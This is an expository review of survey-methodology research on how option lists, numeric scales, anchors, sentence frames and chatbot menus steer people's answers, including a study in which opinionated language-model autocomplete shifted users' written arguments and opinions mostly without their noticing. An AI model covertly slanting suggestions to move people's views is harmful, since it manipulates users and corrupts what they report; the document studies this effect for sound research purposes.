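If 40% of respondents prefer one of four options, but 10% of all respondents simply take whichever option comes first, the preferred option gets 46% when it is listed first, 36% when it is listed elsewhere, and 38.5% on average when the order is shuffled. Shuffling treats the options equally, but it makes popular options look slightly less popular and unpopular ones slightly more popular. Pew generally doesn't shuffle scales such as "excellent" to "poor", because their order helps people answer. It can instead reverse the scale for half the respondents.

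Another remedy is to split the list into separate yes/no questions. Pew Research Center (2019) compared lists where people tick all that apply with questions that require an answer for each item. Across 21 web surveys between 2015 and 2018, item order shifted answers by an average of 3 percentage points in the tick lists and 0 points in the item-by-item questions. Pew also found that item-by-item questions tend to produce more accurate answers, and it now generally avoids tick lists.

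Yes/no questions also have drawbacks. Some people tend to say yes whatever the question, which survey researchers call acquiescence. A respondent with a mild or mixed view has to pick a side. And like a list of options, a series of yes/no questions covers only the items that somebody thought to include. For example, an employee who answers "no" to "Would you like to work from home on Mondays?" may want to work from home on every other day.

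### Menus in chatbots

Chatbots increasingly ask a question or two before they carry out a request. A short menu is a convenient format because picking an option can be quicker and less error-prone than writing an answer. *Choose, Don't Label* (2026) tested this with people who had to indicate what they wanted a computer program to do. They answered multiple-choice questions 38% more accurately than questions that asked them to supply the program's correct output for a given input. However, these tasks had right answers, and the alternative often involved typing out whole tables, so the result is weak evidence about questions like "What matters to you in a job?"

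In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) examined how lists of options affect people's later behaviour. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock. The assistant first asked half of them two questions with two options each, such as whether they would rather install the lock themselves or have someone do it. Everyone then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement stated in the instructions.

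People who had answered the menus spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty recommendations unchanged, compared with 39% for the others. The menu group accepted 60% of the faulty recommendations when the fault was in a part of the decision that a menu had covered, and 43% when it was elsewhere. One faulty recommendation let the user install the lock themselves, as they wanted, but delivery took two weeks and the deadline was one week.

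Zheng and colleagues suggest that people may treat a matter as settled once the assistant has asked about it. People may also recognise their own choice in the recommendation and read the rest less carefully. The experiment can't separate these explanations, and it had no group that answered open questions, so being asked any kind of question may produce the effect. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that respondents will reliably correct an interviewer's mistakes after choosing from its menus. They may not complain either, since participants rated the menu questions about 8 out of 10 for usefulness and felt better understood than the people who got no questions.

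### Settling for a good enough option

People often have good reasons to accept an option that doesn't quite fit. Park, Donahue and Raghavan (2026) argue in *When to Ask a Question* that a rational user of an AI tool may accept output that is "good enough" because improving it would take more time than it is worth. They have generated e-mails, images and travel plans in mind, but the same reasoning applies to lists of options. If an option falls short of what someone wants by d, and writing her own answer would take effort c, she does best to pick the option whenever d is smaller than c.

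Choosing the closest option works well for someone planning a holiday, since she saves time and gets a decent plan. In a survey of values, the same behaviour creates errors, and the researcher can't distinguish respondents whose view matches the option exactly from those who rounded to it. Respondents also gain little from being precise, because the survey doesn't use their answers to help them, so they may accept a worse fit than they would from a chatbot that does.

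Park and colleagues also use a mathematical model to study when a tool should ask at all. Each user has n yes/no preferences. Users come from two groups with opposite tastes, and any single preference departs from the group's taste with probability p. The tool asks about k preferences and guesses the rest, and the user's benefit is

U = n − k − B

where B is the number of wrong guesses. Each question costs as much as one wrong guess.

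If each user has ten preferences, each preference has a 10% chance of differing from the taste of the user's group, and 90% of users are in the larger group, the tool maximises the average benefit by asking nothing and always guessing the larger group's taste. It then gets nine out of ten preferences right for the average user in the larger group and one out of ten for the average user in the smaller one. A designer who cares about more than the average may want to ask more questions. Using 5,000 people's rankings of ten kinds of sushi and a smaller penalty per question, Park and colleagues found that four questions gave the best average result. With a strong enough aversion to inequality, the best number rose to nine or ten.

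The model assumes every answer is true, so it doesn't account for steering. But a list of options can produce the same inequality. If its author fills it with the most common answers, people with common tastes find an exact match and everyone else has to choose the closest option.

### Menus compared with open questions

No experiment seems to have compared lists of options with open questions when the same language model asks people about their values. The closest is *Ask Before You Optimize* (Ge, Lin and colleagues, 2026), which used simulated users. In each of 100 cases, a model had to discover facts missing from a business problem, such as whether a courier must return to the starting point. A second model, playing the user, knew these facts but answered only what the first model asked.

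In one format, every question came with three options, and the simulated user had to choose the closest. Another format added a fourth option for a free-text correction. In the third, the questions were open. The results for the model DeepSeek V4 Pro were:

| Format | Cases in which the questions covered every important missing fact | Unconfirmed assumptions per case | Questions per case |
|---|---|---|---|
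| Three options | 44.7% | 0.77 | 2.4 |
| Three options plus free text | 50.6% | 0.69 | 2.4 |
| Open question | 47.2% | 0.68 | 3.2 |

Adding a free-text option to the menu helped, and this model did slightly better with that format than with open questions. But Claude Opus 4.8 scored 58.3% with both formats, and the other two models that Ge and colleagues tested did better with open questions.

These figures probably overstate how well option lists work. In the 1,129 answers that Ge and colleagues checked, none of the three options fitted in 132 cases, and the simulated user wrote a correction every time. Pew's voters and Schuman and Scott's respondents went outside the listed options far less often. The score also measures whether a question reached the missing fact, not whether the answer was accurate, so it doesn't fall when a user settles for the nearest option.

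### What GATE found about question types

Li and colleagues compared question types on real people in the GATE experiment. GPT-4 questioned each person for up to five minutes and then predicted their choices. The researchers divided 388 participants among three topics (news, stealing bread and e-mail addresses) and six methods, with 20 to 30 people for each combination they tested.

Li and colleagues mainly compared GPT-4's questions with having people describe their own preferences in a short paragraph. For the news topic, they added two older methods, in which people judged real articles that software picked either at random or for variety. They scored each prediction by the probability that GPT-4 gave to the person's actual answer. If GPT-4 put the chance of a "yes" at 80%, it scored 0.8 when the person said yes and 0.2 when the person said no. They also tracked how this score improved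 from minute to minute, so methods that raised it quickly did better.

All three of GPT-4's question types did better than having no information about the person. The improvement was statistically significant in every task except e-mail, where only the invented cases, such as a sample address to accept or reject, produced a significant gain. GPT-4's questions did better than the written paragraphs in 6 of 10 comparisons on the first measure and 7 of 10 on the second. Yes/no questions beat the paragraphs on every topic, though the groups in the bread task were too small to establish significance. Open questions significantly outperformed both older methods on news.

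On a scale from 1 to 7, participants generally rated answering questions as less mentally demanding than writing a paragraph, especially when they only had to judge cases or answer yes/no questions. They also reported that the questions raised considerations they hadn't anticipated. This helps people work out what they want, but makes it harder for a researcher to learn what they already had in mind.

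Participants could type whatever they liked in reply to the yes/no questions. When asked whether to allow subdomains and special characters in e-mail addresses, one participant said yes to subdomains and underscores but no to plus signs. Yes and no buttons would have lost most of that detail. The experiment therefore shows that specific questions are useful when people can qualify their answers, but it doesn't show that restricting the answers helps.

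The GATE results are also early and come from tests of a 2023 version of GPT-4 with small groups. Later systems focus more on the information they still lack. Ge and colleagues compared six open-question methods, and an adapted version of GATE came second, covering every important missing fact in 56.0% of cases. ORPilot, a system that interviews users about optimisation problems, reached 58.3%. In the menu format, Ge and colleagues' own method kept a running list of gaps and reached 67.5%, but it asked roughly ten questions per case, twice as many as GATE. All of these tests measured how well the methods found facts that the simulated user already knew.

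People don't always have a preference to report, so *Beyond expert users* (2026) argues that AI agents should help people form preferences as well as ask for them. In its human study, participants imagined shopping for a sweater and answered questions about ten features, such as the neckline. The study classified their replies by whether the preference was already settled. Someone with no view on necklines may welcome a list of options, and her choice may be real enough to guide a purchase, but it would be a mistake to report that choice as a view she held before she saw the list.

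### Why good predictions don't rule out steering

The answers to a question can predict someone's choices well on the subjects the question names but not on others. Suppose someone chooses jobs by pay and by how quiet the workplace is, and the interviewer asks only about pay. If 90 of 100 test choices depend on pay and the other 10 on quiet, a model that learns her views on pay and guesses the rest will get about 95 right. The score counts every choice equally, so it will be this high even if she cares most about quiet.

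Predictions can also be accurate when the answers are biased. If a question leads everyone to rate their interest in health articles one point too high, the ratings still show who is more interested. A model that has learned how such ratings relate to choices can therefore predict those choices well, but a researcher who publishes the average rating will overstate interest by one point.

Li and colleagues also selected the specific articles, situations and addresses that people accepted or rejected in the test, so a preference that made no difference to those cases could not affect the score. An interview about values usually has no agreed set of later choices to predict, and choosing that set raises the same problem as writing a list of options. Asking some respondents an open question, as Pew did in 2008, at least shows how many of them give an answer that the list leaves out.

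## Number ranges, scales and starting figures

Numbers in a question can steer answers in three ways. People read a range as a clue to what is usual and adjust their answers to fit. A single number can act as an anchor, even when everyone knows it is arbitrary. A range can also exclude answers outside it. All three effects could influence answers to the employer's question about home working, which mentions "two or three" days.

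### What a scale suggests about other people

In 1985, Schwarz, Hippler, Deutsch and Strack asked 132 German adults how many hours a day they watched television. Half ticked an answer on a scale with low numbers and half on a scale with high ones. Schwarz (1988), in *Assessing frequency reports of mundane behaviors*, gives the results:

| Low scale | % | High scale | % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to ½ hour | 7.4 | Up to 2½ hours | 62.5 |
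| ½ to 1 hour | 17.7 | 2½ to 3 hours | 23.4 |
| 1 to 1½ hours | 26.5 | 3 to 3½ hours | 7.8 |
| 1½ to 2 hours | 14.7 | 3½ to 4 hours | 4.7 |
| 2 to 2½ hours | 17.7 | 4 to 4½ hours | 1.6 |
| More than 2½ hours | 16.2 | More than 4½ hours | 0 |

Of the people given the low scale, 16.2% (11 of 68) reported watching more than two and a half hours of television a day, compared with 37.5% (24 of 64) of those given the high scale. With samples this small, the 21-point gap has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. But the effect itself was one of ten that replicated consistently when *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated 13 psychology experiments with 6,344 people in 36 samples.

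Few people can count the hours they watch television, so they use the scale to estimate. According to Schwarz, respondents assume the researcher knows roughly how much people watch and has put the average person near the middle of the scale, and they place themselves relative to that person. Most people who saw the high scale still chose its lowest option, so respondents don't simply tick the middle.

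Schwarz and a colleague tested whether the result came from embarrassment about ticking the most extreme box. They asked American students about their own viewing, a friend's, or that of a typical student at their university. The scale mattered least when students described themselves, which is where embarrassment should have made it matter most. For the typical student, 71% estimated more than ten hours a week on the high scale and 13% on the low one, a gap of 58 points. The gap was 37 points for friends and 32 for the students themselves, because people rely on the scale more when they know less about the person.

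A scale can also change what people think the question is about. Schwarz describes an experiment that asked people how often they felt "really irritated". All respondents read the same question, but those whose scale ran from several times a day to less than once a week later gave milder examples of irritation than those whose scale ran from several times a year to less than once every three months. If a language-model interviewer asks how often someone's work feels meaningful, "a few times a day or a few times a year?", the frequencies it offers could likewise change what the person takes "meaningful" to mean.

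The scale also affects answers to later questions. Germans who got the low television scale reported less viewing, yet they rated television as more important in their lives, presumably because they had just ticked a box near the top of the scale. In a second study, people who had used the high scale were more satisfied with the variety of their leisure time, even when several unrelated questions came in between.

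### Numbers that pull answers towards themselves

*Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes an unpublished study in which 40 people answered questions about headaches, believing they were taking part in market research. They were asked how many other headache products they had tried. Those who heard the question followed by "1? 2? 3?" reported 3.3 products on average, while those who heard "1? 5? 10?" reported 5.2. The numbers didn't limit the answers, because an average of 3.3 means that some people in the first group answered above three.

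This experiment doesn't separate anchoring from the scale effect, since respondents can also infer from "1? 5? 10?" that ten is a normal number of products to have tried. To rule out such inferences, psychologists use numbers that carry no information about the answer. *An Analysis of Dollar Responses to Public Issues* (Kahneman, Ritov and Schkade, 1999) describes a study in which people wrote down the last four digits of their social security number and said whether the local phone book listed more or fewer doctors than that number. They then estimated how many doctors it listed, and people with higher digits gave higher estimates.

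Kahneman and colleagues think anchoring will occur if a person is unsure of the answer and something makes her consider a number as a possible answer. A number mentioned in passing may not get that consideration. Chapman and Johnson (2000), in *Incorporating the Irrelevant*, review an experiment in which people did calculations with large numbers before estimating how common cancer is. Five pages of calculations raised the estimates, but one page didn't. The question "Would you accept, say, 10%?" is much more direct, because the respondent has to consider 10% as an answer to reply.

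The number also has to be in the same unit as the answer to affect it. In another study from the review, researchers asked some Toronto residents whether they would pay $25 to clean up lakes, and asked others about $200. Residents who then estimated the average person's contribution gave mean estimates of $14 after the low figure and $36 after the high one. Others instead estimated what percentage of residents would pay $100, and their answers, 24% and 29%, did not differ reliably.

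Absurd numbers also shift people's estimates. People who had considered whether Einstein first visited the United States in 1215 or in 1992 shifted their estimates about as far as people who had considered plausible years. Warning people about the anchor didn't reduce the effect in the studies that Chapman and Johnson review, and paying them for accuracy reduced it very little if at all.

A number in one question can affect the answer to another question a week later. Loftus showed 40 students a film in which eight demonstrators disrupted a class, then asked some of them whether the leader of "the four demonstrators" was a man and asked the others the same about "the twelve demonstrators". A week later, students whose question had mentioned four recalled seeing 6.4 demonstrators on average, and those whose question had mentioned twelve recalled 8.9. Only a tenth of each group repeated the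 number from the question, and the difference remained when Loftus excluded those students.

### Measuring the pull

Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman proposed a measure of anchoring in 1995. They first asked one group for estimates without mentioning any number, and took the 15th and 85th percentiles of the answers as the low and high anchors. Two more groups then said whether the true value was above or below one of the anchors before giving their own estimate. The anchoring index is

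(median answer after high anchor − median answer after low anchor) / (high anchor − low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect on the answers, and an index of 1 means the answers differed by as much as the anchors did. The median index was 0.49 across 20 questions on facts such as the length of the Amazon. The index uses medians because a few very large answers can dominate an average.

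Suppose a language-model interviewer asks what chance of a week's nausea people would accept from a drug that cured their back pain. It asks a third of them without mentioning a number, a third "would you accept, say, 10%?" and a third "would you accept, say, 50%?" Everyone then gives the highest chance they would accept. With invented results:

| Wording | Median answer |
|---|---|
| No number | 20% |
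| "Say, 10%?" | 15% |
| "Say, 50%?" | 33% |

The index is (33 − 15) / (50 − 10) = 18 / 40 = 0.45. The calculation leaves out the group that heard no number, but comparison with that group shows that the low figure lowered the median by 5 points and the high figure raised it by 13. Researchers who used only "say, 10%" would report a median of 15% and couldn't tell from their data that another number could have more than doubled it.

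The problem is worse when the model adapts the number to the conversation. If older people tend to be given "10%" and younger people "50%", the two groups' answers could differ by 18 points even if their views are the same.

### Arbitrary prices that fit together

Anchoring is hard to notice because people's answers remain sensible relative to one another. In *Coherent Arbitrariness*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students said whether they would pay a price equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay. For the keyboard, the fifth of students with the highest digits offered $56 on average, compared with $16 for the fifth with the lowest. These were real offers, since a random procedure decided whether each student bought something.

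Yet more than 95% of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. They knew which product they valued more, but not how much it was worth to them in dollars. Ariely and colleagues call this "coherent arbitrariness". They suggest that people's first answer is partly arbitrary and that they then keep later answers consistent with it.

Unfamiliarity with the products doesn't explain the effect. In a second experiment, people listened to an unpleasant noise and then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it again. Those who had first considered a payment of 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, while those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40. People who saw no figure asked for 44 cents, which was not significantly different from the 10-cent group. All groups asked for more when the noise was longer, and the gap between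 them persisted over nine rounds.

The first number also affected answers more than later ones did. In another experiment, people considered payments of 10, 50 and 90 cents for three different noises, in either rising or falling order. For the last noise, people who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents on average, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. So an interviewer that mentions a high number by mistake probably can't correct the error by mentioning a low one.

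Consistent answers can mislead here, although they are usually a sign of a good interview. If a respondent says she would give up 5% of her pay for one day at home and 10% for two, her answers look like a considered preference, but so would 10% and 20%. Their consistency therefore doesn't show whether one day at home is worth 5% of her pay to her or 10%.

### Answers beyond the ends of a range

*Response alternatives* (Schwarz and colleagues, 1990) discusses question constraint, survey researchers' term for respondents' assumption that they have to work within the answers provided. Everyone could answer truthfully on the television scales because the top and bottom categories were open-ended. The scales only lost detail, since "up to 2½ hours" covers both people who never watch and people who watch every evening. By contrast, a question such as "What risk would you accept, between 5% and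 20%?" excludes some answers, including zero.

Suppose five people would accept risks of 5%, 10%, 20%, 40% and 80%. Their average is 31%. If the question allows nothing above 20% and the last two people choose 20%, the average falls to 15%. The median stays at 20%, as it does whenever the limit changes only the answers above the median.

When a range cuts off some people's answers, those answers pile up at the end of the range, and people whose answers fit within it are unaffected. Anchoring can shift their answers too. A researcher who sees answers pile up at 20%, where the range ends, therefore has good reason to suspect the range, though people also like to give round numbers such as 20%.

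### Asking what people would pay

Economists have struggled with these problems for decades, because they use surveys to put a money value on things that nobody sells, such as the survival of seabirds. They call this method contingent valuation, and they have used four main ways of asking for the amount.

In a bidding game, the interviewer names a price and raises it after each yes or lowers it after each no, until the answer changes. The starting price tends to pull the final amount towards it, an effect economists call starting-point bias. A language-model interviewer can easily drift into an unplanned bidding game by asking "Would you accept 10%?" and then "What about 15%?"

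A payment card avoids a single starting price by listing many amounts for the respondent to choose from. But the card is also a scale, and if people read it as they read the television scales, a card that runs to $500 will produce higher answers than one that runs to $50. The $50 card also has no option for someone who would pay $80.

A yes/no price question resembles a vote. Each respondent hears one price and says whether she would support the measure at that price, and different groups hear different prices. Researchers estimate how much respondents value the measure on average from how quickly the share of yes answers falls as the price rises. Supporters argue that this gives people no reason to misstate what they want.

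Green, Jacowitz and colleagues (1998), in *Referendum contingent valuation, anchoring, and willingness to pay for public goods*, tested whether a starting figure shifts people's answers. They asked visitors to a San Francisco science museum how much they would pay to save 50,000 seabirds a year and to reduce car accidents, and also asked factual questions, such as the height of the tallest redwood. Some visitors gave only their own figure. Others first answered yes/no questions about specific figures, then gave their own. For the seabirds, the average amount visitors said they would pay was $20.30 if they were first asked about $5 and $143.12 if they were first asked about $400.

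The yes/no answers also implied values that were too high. Averaged over all five questions, only 4.3% of the open answers exceeded the highest figure, but 21.6% of visitors who heard that figure judged it too low. Kahneman and colleagues report that the average value calculated from the yes/no answers was about four times the average of the open answers for the two payment questions and about three times for the three factual questions.

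Green and colleagues conclude that anchoring, rather than a difference in incentives, probably explains why yes/no prices produce higher values. The redwood question makes this persuasive, since nobody has a motive to exaggerate the tree's height. A general tendency to say yes can't explain everything either. Jacowitz and Kahneman's earlier experiment asked whether a quantity was "more or less" than a high anchor, a question with no yes answer, and 27% said more when only 15% should have. But the gap in the museum was larger for payments than for facts, so there may be another cause as well.

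The prices offered add further uncertainty. *Referendum contingent valuation estimates* found that the random assignment of prices to respondents can by itself change the estimated value by a surprising amount. Parsons and Myers (2017) point out that researchers often set the highest price too low, although the accuracy of the estimate depends heavily on the people who would pay the most. Suppose 10% of respondents still say yes at the highest price, $200. Counting them at $200 gives the right average if that is the most they would pay, but an average $40 too low if they would pay $600 on average. Researchers can't tell from the survey which is true.

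When an open question asks how much people would pay toward a cause, the interviewer doesn't have to suggest a number, but the answers are noisy. Some people use large numbers for everything and others use small ones. As a result, in one study that Kahneman and colleagues report, differences between the causes explained only 4% of the variation in stated payments, compared with 8% to 16% of the variation in ratings such as importance. People also tend to say they would pay more than they actually do.

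Instructions can also introduce an anchor into an open question. *PRISM-X* (2026), an experiment on personalised chatbots, asked people for the most they would pay for a weekly subscription to each of four AI models. Participants first worked through practice questions in which imaginary customers bid between $2 and $9, so they had several possible answers in mind before giving their own. The study's payment rule gave people an incentive to state their true maximum, but Ariely and colleagues found strong anchoring even with the same kind of rule.

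### Acceptable risks and trade-off weights

An interviewer asking about someone's values may ask for numbers even less familiar than prices. Few people have ever worked out what chance of nausea they would accept, or how many times more important privacy is to them than convenience. These questions easily meet Kahneman and colleagues' condition of uncertainty, so anchors are likely to have a strong effect.

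Starting figures, or anchors, may affect the number people give much more than the decision behind it. *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors* (Brewer, Chapman and colleagues, 2007) found large anchoring effects when doctors and patients judged a medical risk, but the treatments they chose didn't differ between the low and high anchors. Making the doctors accountable for their judgements didn't reduce the anchoring. Participants judged how large a risk was, not how much risk was acceptable, but the result suggests that a patient's stated maximum acceptable risk of, say, 15% is a poor guide to what they would refuse.

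Ariely and colleagues found a similar split. People who had priced the noise then ranked it among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk was off. The anchor had changed their prices but not their rankings. Rankings therefore look safer than amounts, although comparing two things can itself change people's views. Kahneman and colleagues describe a study in which people put a price on environmental and public health problems one at a time. Of those who stated different amounts, only 41% offered more for the health problem. When others had to choose between the two, 66% chose health.

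An anchor distorts a set of trade-off weights only if it changes some weights proportionally more than others. Suppose a respondent would give privacy a weight of 20, price 10 and convenience 10, so that privacy accounts for half the total. If a high starting figure doubles all three weights, privacy still accounts for half. If it doubles only the first, the weights are 40, 10 and 10, and privacy rises to two thirds. The noise experiments point towards the first outcome when the items are alike, but this may not hold for things as different as privacy and price. A question about an acceptable level of risk asks for a single figure, so any shift in that figure changes the answer.

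Rating scales avoid some of these problems, but respondents also read meaning into the numbers on them. In *Rating Scales*, Schwarz, Knäuper and colleagues asked a representative sample of German adults how successful they had been in life, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the scale ran from 0 to 10, 34% placed themselves between 0 and 5, but when it ran from −5 to +5, only 13% chose the equivalent range of −5 to 0. Apparently people took 0 to mean a lack of success and −5 to mean failure.

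### Chatbots as advisers, and models that are anchored themselves

Recent experiments have tested whether advice from a chatbot protects people from anchors. For *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), the British consultancy BIT recruited 3,793 adults in the UK and US. It asked some of them whether more or fewer than 100 babies are born in the US each day, and asked others the same question with 50,000. It told participants that the number was random, then asked for their own estimate. The higher number raised the median estimate by 24,000 among people without a chatbot (an anchoring index of about 0.48) and by 2,000 among those who had to consult Google's Gemini before answering (about 0.04).

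The model could supply the correct answer to this question, about 9,900, but it can't look up how much risk a respondent finds acceptable. Also, 94% of people without the chatbot finished the survey, compared with 70% of those with it, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

An adviser's number can also be an anchor. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), people estimated a quantity in pathology images on their own, then again after seeing an AI system's figure. They gave the AI's figure an average weight of 0.51, which puts the final estimate roughly halfway between their first estimate and the AI's. They moved towards the AI's figure whether it made their estimate better or worse. Some movement was sensible, though, because the figure, unlike a random number, was meant to inform them.

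In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants decided how to split £97 between themselves and a malaria charity if they won a lottery. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT and others with a person, but neither conversation changed their choices. Those who got advice had already stated a preference and may have wanted to stay consistent with it, whereas people in an interview often see a number before they answer.

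Other studies use simulated respondents, meaning language models that play the person interviewed. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) gave OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B questions with anchors. The median anchoring index was exactly 0 for facts the model knew and between 0.90 and 1.01 for invented quantities, where the model essentially repeated the anchor. People usually fall in between because they tend to have only partial knowledge. Simulated respondents are therefore a poor way to find out how far a number will move real people's answers.

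*The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) tested several biases in seven models and found that longer reasoning didn't reduce anchoring, the only bias that ran in the human direction in all seven. Telling models to restate every number in the question before answering reduced anchoring slightly on all five test questions, but the reduction wasn't statistically significant. Results also depend on how researchers set up the test, which *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) demonstrated with 2,430 combinations of nine models and different instructions, anchors and questions. Anchoring matters mainly after the interview, when the model has to estimate a preference from a transcript that contains numbers.

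None of these experiments had an interviewing model suggest a number to a person describing her own values. The experiments on people remain the best guide to that case, and they give little reason to think that introducing a number with "say" makes it harmless. BIT's participants knew their number was random, but it still moved the median by 24,000.

The interviewer in *How can LLMs Support Policy Researchers?* (2026) asked people about the economic effects of AI. Like Geiecke and Jaravel's interviewer, it was instructed not to suggest possible answers. Read strictly, that rule also forbids example figures such as "say, 10%". But a model might not apply it to a number meant to clarify a question, because such a number doesn't look much like an opinion.

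## Fill-in-the-blank sentences and answers drafted by the model

A fill-in-the-blank sentence needs no example, option or number, so an interviewer told not to suggest answers could use one without obviously breaking the rule. Its grammar still restricts the answer. A language model can also write the answer itself, as a suggested reply, an autocompleted sentence or a draft for the respondent to approve. The evidence of steering is much stronger in those cases.

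### How a frame narrows the answer

In the sentence "The most important thing an AI should protect is ___", the word "protect" presupposes what the AI is for. A respondent who mainly wants AI to cure diseases has to recast this as protecting health. "The most important thing" presupposes that one thing outranks the rest and leaves room for only one answer. The blank is easiest to fill with a noun, such as "privacy" or "children", and there is no natural place for "it depends who is asking" or for the view that protecting things is a job for people.

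Allowing only one answer can hide a value that everyone shares. Suppose a third of respondents put privacy first, a third put children first and a third put democracy first, but all of them put honesty second. Honesty then gets no mentions, although it may be the only thing they all agree on.

The question "What, if anything, should an AI protect?" keeps the idea of protection but drops the ranking, so respondents can name several things. "If anything" also makes "nothing" an acceptable answer. "How should an AI behave?" drops protection as well, but it is so broad that some people won't know what sort of answer is expected. Fill-in-the-blank sentences are easy to complete partly because they make this clear, but doing so also steers the answers.

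The frame "When ___, I care about ___" lets respondents choose the situation, and they can complete it several times. One person might write, "When a friend is ill, I care about being there," and "When I'm at work, I care about being left alone." Researchers learn when each value applies, which the frame about protection leaves out. But this frame presupposes that what people care about varies with the situation, so someone who thinks honesty always matters has to invent an occasion for it. It also doesn't mention AI, so someone would have to work out what the answers imply for how an AI should act.

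Some fill-in-the-blank sentences leave the respondent almost no choice of answer. Holaday, Smith and Sherry (2000), in *Sentence Completion Tests*, describe a test for Alzheimer's disease that includes sentences with only one or two fitting endings, where failure to find the obvious word is the symptom. In an interview about values, the answer to such a sentence would mostly show that the respondent knows the language.

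People can reject what a fill-in-the-blank sentence assumes, but doing so takes some effort and the answer may look odd. *Leveraging on large language model to classify sentences* lists sample completions that experts had rated for ego development, roughly how maturely someone makes sense of themselves and other people. For "The thing I like about myself is", the samples include "my hair", "my personality" and "nothing". The experts gave the first two a score of 2 and gave "nothing", the only reply that rejected the premise, the lowest score, 1.5. Both sample completions of "Women are lucky because" accept that women are lucky, and anyone who disagreed would have to abandon the sentence.

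### Sentence-completion tests and phrase-completion scales

Psychologists have used unfinished sentences to study personality since at least 1930. They call the opening words a stem. Holaday and colleagues reviewed 15 such tests and found that the evidence for their reliability was very uneven. Several test developers had not reported reliability.

The most popular sentence-completion test was the Rotter Incomplete Sentences Blank, which has 40 stems. Scorers judge whether each completion is positive, neutral or a sign of conflict. Agreement between scorers ranged from 0.44 to 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement. When people retook the test six months to three years later, their scores correlated at 0.38 to 0.54, although some of them had presumably changed in the meantime. Scorers agreed more closely on the 36-stem Washington University test, which measures ego development, with agreement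 of 0.89 to 0.96. *A growing concern for meaning* also describes this test as highly reliable and cites extensive evidence that it measures what it should.

These figures depend on trained scorers who follow a detailed manual. In Holaday and colleagues' survey of psychologists, only 7 of the 39 who answered the question about adult clients scored the test according to its instructions, while 6 sometimes did and 26 did not. Seventeen of the 60 survey respondents said they used these tests to get "quotable quotes". A language model that reads a completed frame and summarizes the person's values is closer to this informal practice than to the Washington University procedure, unless someone gives it a scoring manual and checks its scores.

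A fill-in-the-blank sentence can steer answers even if it is perfectly reliable. Two scorers can agree that "privacy" is an answer about privacy, and the respondent can write "privacy" again next year, but the word "protect" in the sentence may have pushed her towards that answer both times. *Sentence Completion Tests With an Empirical Foundation* (2026) systematically reviews the reliability and validity of the Rotter and Washington University tests. Both matter for a personality test, but they don't show how the same people would have answered a direct question.

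Fill-in-the-blank sentences can be useful when researchers want short texts that are easy to compare. In *Affective language and transdiagnostic symptom burden in clinically referred adolescents*, researchers gave adolescents 24 Turkish sentence stems, such as "My mother…" and "I wish I…". They removed the stems before analysing the emotional language in the replies, so that they counted only words the adolescents had written. This is a sensible precaution for counting words, but it can't remove the stems' influence on what the adolescents chose to write.

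Phrase-completion scales pair the start of a sentence with a row of numbers. The social-work researchers David Hodge and David Gillespie proposed them in 2003 as an alternative to agree-disagree scales. One item begins "I am aware of the presence of God or the Divine", and respondents finish it by marking a number from 0 ("never") to 10 ("continually"). Zero is supposed to mean a complete absence of the thing measured, and the numbers are supposed to make the steps between answers more equal.

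Respondents choose how often or how much, so the format avoids asking for plain agreement, which some people give to almost anything. But an item about feeling God's presence still presupposes that God exists. An atheist and a believer who never feels that presence would both mark 0, for different reasons, and more equal steps wouldn't help a researcher tell them apart.

No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people either a sentence frame or a direct question about their values and compared the answers. The claims above about "protect" and "the most important thing" therefore rest on grammar and on what is known about question wording in general. They are plausible, but the size of the effects is unknown. A split ballot could measure them fairly cheaply by counting how many people mention protection when the word isn't in the question.

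### When the model finishes the sentence

Autocompletion reverses the roles, so the respondent starts the sentence and the model finishes it. In an example from Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, a person writing about the death penalty typed "In my view". The model added that the death penalty should be illegal in America and gave a constitutional argument.

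In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of such suggestions by having 1,506 Americans write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group of 507 wrote without help. The others saw suggestions from GPT-3, which the researchers had instructed to argue either that social media is good (508 people) or that it is bad (491 people). A suggestion appeared about a second and a half after the writer paused, and the writer could accept it word by word with the tab key.

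Independent judges rated the sentences without knowing the writers' opinions. Compared with the control group, people were about twice as likely to argue that social media is good if they had the favourable model, and about twice as likely to argue that it is bad if they had the critical one. Writing with the models also seems to have affected people's own opinions. In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable model said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of the control group.

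Jakesch and colleagues express these shifts in opinion as

d = (average with the model − average without it) / standard deviation

where the standard deviation measures how widely individual answers vary. The shift was 0.22 for the favourable model and 0.19, in the opposite direction, for the critical one. These are small effects by the usual standards of psychology, but they came from a single writing task that took about six minutes.

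Laziness explains only part of the result. People wrote 63% of their sentences entirely by themselves and accepted only 11.5% whole from the model. Posts finished in under 160 seconds differed most from the control group's, but people who spent four to six minutes still wrote more in line with the model than the control group did.

Most people didn't notice the slant in the model's suggestions. Of those who probably shared the model's opinion, 10% thought the suggestions were unbalanced, compared with 30% of those who probably disagreed with it. At the end, Jakesch and colleagues also asked everyone what they had believed before the task, and even these answers differed depending on which model people had used. Asking respondents to remember their original opinion therefore doesn't reliably undo the effect.

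### Whether warnings help

Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and others tested warnings, which the 2023 experiment had not done, in a follow-up published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. The follow-up consisted of two experiments with 2,582 people in total, according to *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026).

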